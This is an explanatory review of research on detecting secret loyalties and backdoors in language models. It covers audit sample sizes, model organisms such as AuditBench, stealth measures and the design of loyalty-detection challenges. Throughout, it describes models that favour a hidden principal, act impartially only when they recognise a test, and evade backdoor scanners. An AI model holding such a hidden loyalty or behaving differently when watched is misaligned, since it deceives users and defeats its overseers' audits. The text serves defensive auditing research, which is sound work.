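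Suppose a model chooses between two equally good options, and picks the one that benefits a certain company 52% of the time. It picks the one that benefits a comparable company 50% of the time. The number of choices the auditor needs for each company is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 52% and 50%, n is about 9,800. If the auditor already knew that an impartial model would score exactly 50%, n could be half as large.

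| Rate for the favoured company, against 50% | Choices needed for each company |
|---|---|
| 60% | 385 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 52% | 9,800 |
| 51% | 39,200 |

Testing 25 likely principals at 9,800 choices each would take 245,000 choices, plus those for the comparison. Chance alone would also make about one innocent candidate look favoured. Using a stricter threshold to limit the chance of any false alarm to about 5% would roughly double the number of choices. These numbers are manageable for short questions, but the auditor needs thousands of different situations, because repeating one question mostly measures the model's answer to that question.

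A loyalty that acts selectively is harder to measure. If a model always favours its principal in 1% of choices and is impartial in the rest, it favours the principal 50.5% of the time overall, and the auditor needs about 157,000 choices for each company. An auditor who knew which 1% to look at would need only a few.

### When the model recognises a test

These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but a model that weighs the risk of exposure may not. If the model recognises half of the tests and answers those impartially, a 52% rate looks like 51%, and the auditor needs four times as many choices. If it recognises 90%, the auditor needs about 100 times the original number, or roughly 980,000, and if it recognises every test, no number is enough.

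The loyalty then works like a backdoor whose trigger is the absence of any sign of a test. When Christiano and colleagues designed their game, they had in mind a similar problem, where a model cooperates only when it sees subtle cues that it is in training. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) explained that current training methods improve a model's average behaviour but give no good guarantee about the worst case. The theorems don't settle this problem, because the inputs on which such a model misbehaves are not chosen at random.

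Defenders have one advantage here that they lack against a password, because the model has to recognise real use from something in its input, and the developer can record that input. Auditors could measure favouritism in these records, or replay real conversations with only the company's name changed. However, the records rarely contain a matched control, and a replay may lack something the model relies on to recognise real use, such as a tool that really sends money. The principal could also send the model a signed message to confirm that a situation was real, but the loyalty would then depend on a password again.

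## Do results on purpose-built test models carry over to real ones?

Nearly all the evidence on both threats comes from model organisms, because confirmed backdoors outside the lab are rare and nobody has shown that a deployed model has a deliberate secret loyalty.

Planting a behaviour in a test model can also change the model in other ways, and a detector may respond to those side effects instead of the behaviour. It would then do well in tests but miss a real attack that lacked them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al.) reports traces that seem to be side effects of this kind. Removing them made the models worse on their own fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data, which suggests overfitting. The paper warns that models fine-tuned this narrowly may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training.

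A scanner that relies on a side effect can also fail when that side effect is missing. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports tests of published scanners on the competition's backdoored language model. All the scanners that work on language models missed the backdoor, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organisers think the scanners look for a statistical signature that training leaves behind and that their backdoor lacks. They have an interest in making the prize look hard to win, but anyone who finds the trigger can check that it works.

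### Damaged model organisms

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) is an informal note on two to three weeks of work. The team tested three collections of models for damage unrelated to the planted behaviour:

- AuditBench, whose models have covert behaviours such as secret loyalties;
- Open Character Training, whose models play characters, such as a poetic or a loving one;
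- models with emergent misalignment, which behave badly in general after training on narrowly harmful data.

The team compared these models with the ones they came from on standard tests of knowledge, instruction-following and needless refusals, and on perplexity over a million tokens of web text. It also scored how coherent each model's preferences were, from 0 to 1.

Most of the organisms still did well on the knowledge test, the kind of check a developer might rely on. But almost all of them lost significant preference coherence, and they generally became worse at following instructions and predicting web text. None stayed close to its original model on all the tests.

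Some of the damage was obvious in the models' writing. One AuditBench model, based on Qwen3-14B, used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original. Others repeated their training data without being asked to. Some AuditBench models had been trained on invented documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. When Arcadia Alignment gave one of these models the words "Imagine a world", it began to write about PRISM-4.

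Among 18,584 completions from the Qwen models trained on such documents, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 of these leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the model's hidden behaviour as an established fact. An estimated 3% of all completions therefore revealed the hidden behaviour unprompted. An auditor who collected 100 completions from similar prompts would have roughly a 95% chance of seeing at least one such leak.

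A team of independent researchers commented that it had found similar leaks in many public model organisms, including backdoored ones. Its tool samples many completions from a model and selects the ones that a trusted reference model finds much less likely. An auditor using this tool found the hidden behaviour in AuditBench models 73% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the best tool in AuditBench's own tests. The team regards this success as a problem, because a truly deceptive future model would not leak in this way. A careless attacker's model might leak, so the tool could still be useful, but its success rate on these organisms is weak evidence of how well it would work against a careful attacker.

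Other commenters thought "fried" was too strong. One of AuditBench's developers said the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning and in a new chat format, which probably explains the broken reasoning. AuditBench's main results came from Llama models. Another commenter argued that perplexity is a poor measure for chat models and that a model trained to be poetic or flattering will likely follow precise instructions less well, but took the loss of preference coherence more seriously. The leaks are also harder to dismiss, although Arcadia Alignment measured their frequency only in Qwen models.

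Arcadia Alignment proposes making model organisms with training that resembles a developer's normal post-training. It also suggests instilling a motive and letting the behaviour follow from it, instead of training the behaviour directly, and looking for ways to preserve the model's ordinary character during further training. It wants developers to use its tests to diagnose problems, not as targets, because a model could score well on all of them and still be unnatural. But the team does not plan to prioritise organisms that are covert or that resist having the behaviour trained away, and research on secret loyalties needs both properties.

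Lamerton and Roger tried to limit damage by penalising their models for drifting from the original model on ordinary conversations. They measured the drift with KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. It stayed below 0.006 in their main models and was 0.020 to 0.024 in those with diluted poison. These changes are small, but they measured them on the same kind of conversation that the penalty covered, so the models could have changed more elsewhere.

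### Why one stealth score is not enough

Even an undamaged model organism tests a detector against only one way of hiding. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers were hidden in three "spaces". Input-space measures show how much the trigger changes the image. Feature-space measures show how much the model's internal activity differs between triggered and ordinary images. Parameter-space measures show whether the backdoor depends on a few identifiable parts of the network.

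The researchers used four datasets and three network designs, but based the main comparison on 76 versions of one design, ResNet-18. They used rank correlation to calculate how closely the measures agreed on which attacks were easiest to see. A correlation of 1 means two measures put the attacks in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
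|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 |
| Feature with parameter | +0.42 |
| Input with feature | −0.09 |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 |

Attacks that changed the image least tended to be slightly easier to detect in the network's parameters. A different attack was the stealthiest in each of the three spaces, and even the most balanced attack was only about average in its worst space.

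An attack that puts the backdoor in a single channel of each layer was an extreme case. On CIFAR-10, it left the images' structure almost unchanged, but its trigger changed the activity of the affected part of the network by 413 units. No other attack on that dataset caused a change of more than 14.3.

A backdoor can also look stealthy because it doesn't work. One attack succeeded 74% of the time when it poisoned 5% of the training images, and triggered images were 1.34 units from ordinary ones in feature space. With 0.3% poisoned, the distance fell to 0.04, but the attack succeeded only 1% of the time. Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their rankings without the weak attacks. The same attacks ranked stealthiest in each space, although two of them had only one version left after the strictest filtering.

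The researchers also compared these measures with the results of ten defences. Each defence tended to do best when the attack was easy to see in the space that the defence examines. An attack that gets past a trigger scanner may therefore still be obvious in the weights, and anyone who calls an attack "undetectable" should specify which spaces were checked.

The numbers apply only to image classifiers. The parameter measures depend on a type of network that language models don't use, and most of the other measures require the trigger. For a continuous loyalty, researchers would have to swap the principal's name instead.

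### The loyalty challenge models

Apart Research held its *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026) with Alfie Lamerton's Formation Research from 24 to 26 July, and invited entrants to test whether backdoor defences transfer to loyalties. For the associated detection challenge, the Hugging Face account Alamerton released *sl-organism-a-7b* and *sl-organism-c-7b*, both fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Entrants had to determine whether each model had a secret loyalty and, if so, what activated it and what the model then did. They received no other details.

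Only challenge participants and safety researchers may use the models, and they have to share their contact information first. In one month, users downloaded the first model 3,363 times and the second 1,562 times.

*A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* describes one entrant's audit of the first model. This was the name-swapping test mentioned earlier, which found a double standard between two companies. The organisers do not appear to have published the answers, so the result is unconfirmed.

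Hackathon entrants also released model organisms. In *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, xero91 published ten small models with loyalties to states, companies, a political leader, an AI executive and ideological movements, each with a matched control. Depending on the model, the loyalty appeared in 50% to 100% of the situations that should activate it, and the best black-box method detected it 20% to 80% of the time. All the activation rates are multiples of one twelfth and all the detection rates are multiples of one fifth, so each model was probably tested about 12 times for activation and about five times for detection.

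bookxd (2026), in *c0_matched*, published the control for a family of models that favour Quillory, a fictional software vendor. Five other fictional vendors compete with it, so an impartial model should choose Quillory one time in six. This avoids two problems with Lamerton and Roger's test, since the loyalty requires no harmful answers and real reputations can't affect the results.

In bookxd's *r2_rep*, the activation condition is that the user works in a regulated industry such as banking. An auditor would normally compare prompts that mention banking with prompts that mention no industry. But some models in this family learned to favour Quillory by default and to stop when the user named an unregulated industry, such as landscape gardening. The usual comparison found a conditional loyalty in only one of four configurations, while adding prompts about unregulated industries revealed it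 in all four.

The control model, which had no loyalty, also produced false alarms. Adding a clause that hinted at one vendor's advertised strengths raised that vendor's share by up to 41.5 percentage points. One of the control's three training runs also showed a statistically significant effect where none existed, which isn't surprising. If each run went through the five comparisons that bookxd lists, at a 5% significance level, at least one false result would turn up across the three runs about half the time.

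None of these models has a broad, strategic loyalty. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, by ShayanShamsi, describes some models as "broad" because they act whenever a relevant subject comes up, with no trigger. But they promote a soft drink or insist that *Shrek* is the best film, which makes them closer to models with a planted preference than to agents working for someone. A research group in the MATS fellowship programme plans to study how many kinds of situation can activate a loyalty and how varied the resulting actions can be, and to test detection and removal methods on the models it builds (MATS, *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*). The group has not yet announced any results.

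### What a shared test bed would need

A fair comparison would start with backdoors and loyalties trained in the same way. Lamerton and Roger came closest, but their backdoor and loyalty differed in both trigger and payload. Researchers could separate the two by training four models from the same base, with similar amounts of data:

| | Fixed sentence | Help for a principal |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed string** | Ordinary backdoor | Password-triggered loyalty |
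| **Kind of situation** | Backdoor triggered by meaning | Narrow loyalty |

If a detector found both models in the top row and missed both in the bottom row, its success would depend on the trigger. If it found both in the left column and missed both in the right, its success would depend more on the payload. Researchers should repeat this test with several installation methods, since AuditBench's results depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. They should also train each model several times, to avoid mistaking the quirks of one run for a general result.

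The test bed also needs models without a backdoor or loyalty. A matched control, like those in *LoyalLens*, shows whether a detector is responding to the rest of the training. Clean decoys with different harmless habits show whether it flags any unusual model. Some tests should contain only clean models, because a real auditor doesn't know whether any model is compromised, whereas the blue team in Balappanawar and colleagues' game knew that one of the two was. If the decoys have the same kinds of damage as the compromised models, a detector can't succeed just by recognising damage.

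Results should include the share of compromised models that a detector catches when it wrongly flags, say, 1% of clean ones. Checking such a low rate takes many decoys. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean models, researchers can be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below p when:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Ruling out error rates above 1% would take about 300 decoys with no errors. No errors on xero91's ten controls would rule out only rates above about 26%. Building the decoys as small add-ons to a single base model would make 300 practical, though decoys built on several base models would be better evidence.

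Finally, attackers should be able to study the detector and retrain their models to evade it. The researchers would then have to measure how often the hidden behaviour still appears, because an attacker who evades detection by breaking the backdoor hasn't beaten the detector. The organisers should also commit to the answers in advance so that they can't change them later. Those running the $51,200 challenge did this by publishing a cryptographic commitment before launch.

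### Sharing models without sharing the method

A commenter on *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* objected that this research is "very dual use", since attackers could also learn from models built to test defences. A co-author agreed but replied that researchers can release the models and findings without explaining how they made the models. The co-author wants defences to mature before real attacks arrive, and sees no better way to achieve this than testing them on artificial examples.

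Researchers have applied this idea unevenly. Access to the challenge models is restricted, and *LoyalLens* published its detection code but not the code that installs a loyalty. xero91 withheld the principals' names but published the full code, and ShayanShamsi published the recipe for the toy loyalties. bookxd argues that open release is justified because the payload is harmless and testing for the hidden condition requires fewer resources than planting it.

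Access restrictions have limits, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. Withholding the method also makes results harder to check, since researchers who don't know how a test model was made can't easily tell whether their detector has found the loyalty or a side effect of the training. Releasing decoys made by the same process would let them test this without knowing the method, and a few trusted reviewers could examine the method in full. Secrecy matters little for a toy preference that ordinary fine-tuning can produce, but it would matter much more if someone learned to build a broad loyalty that survives an audit.
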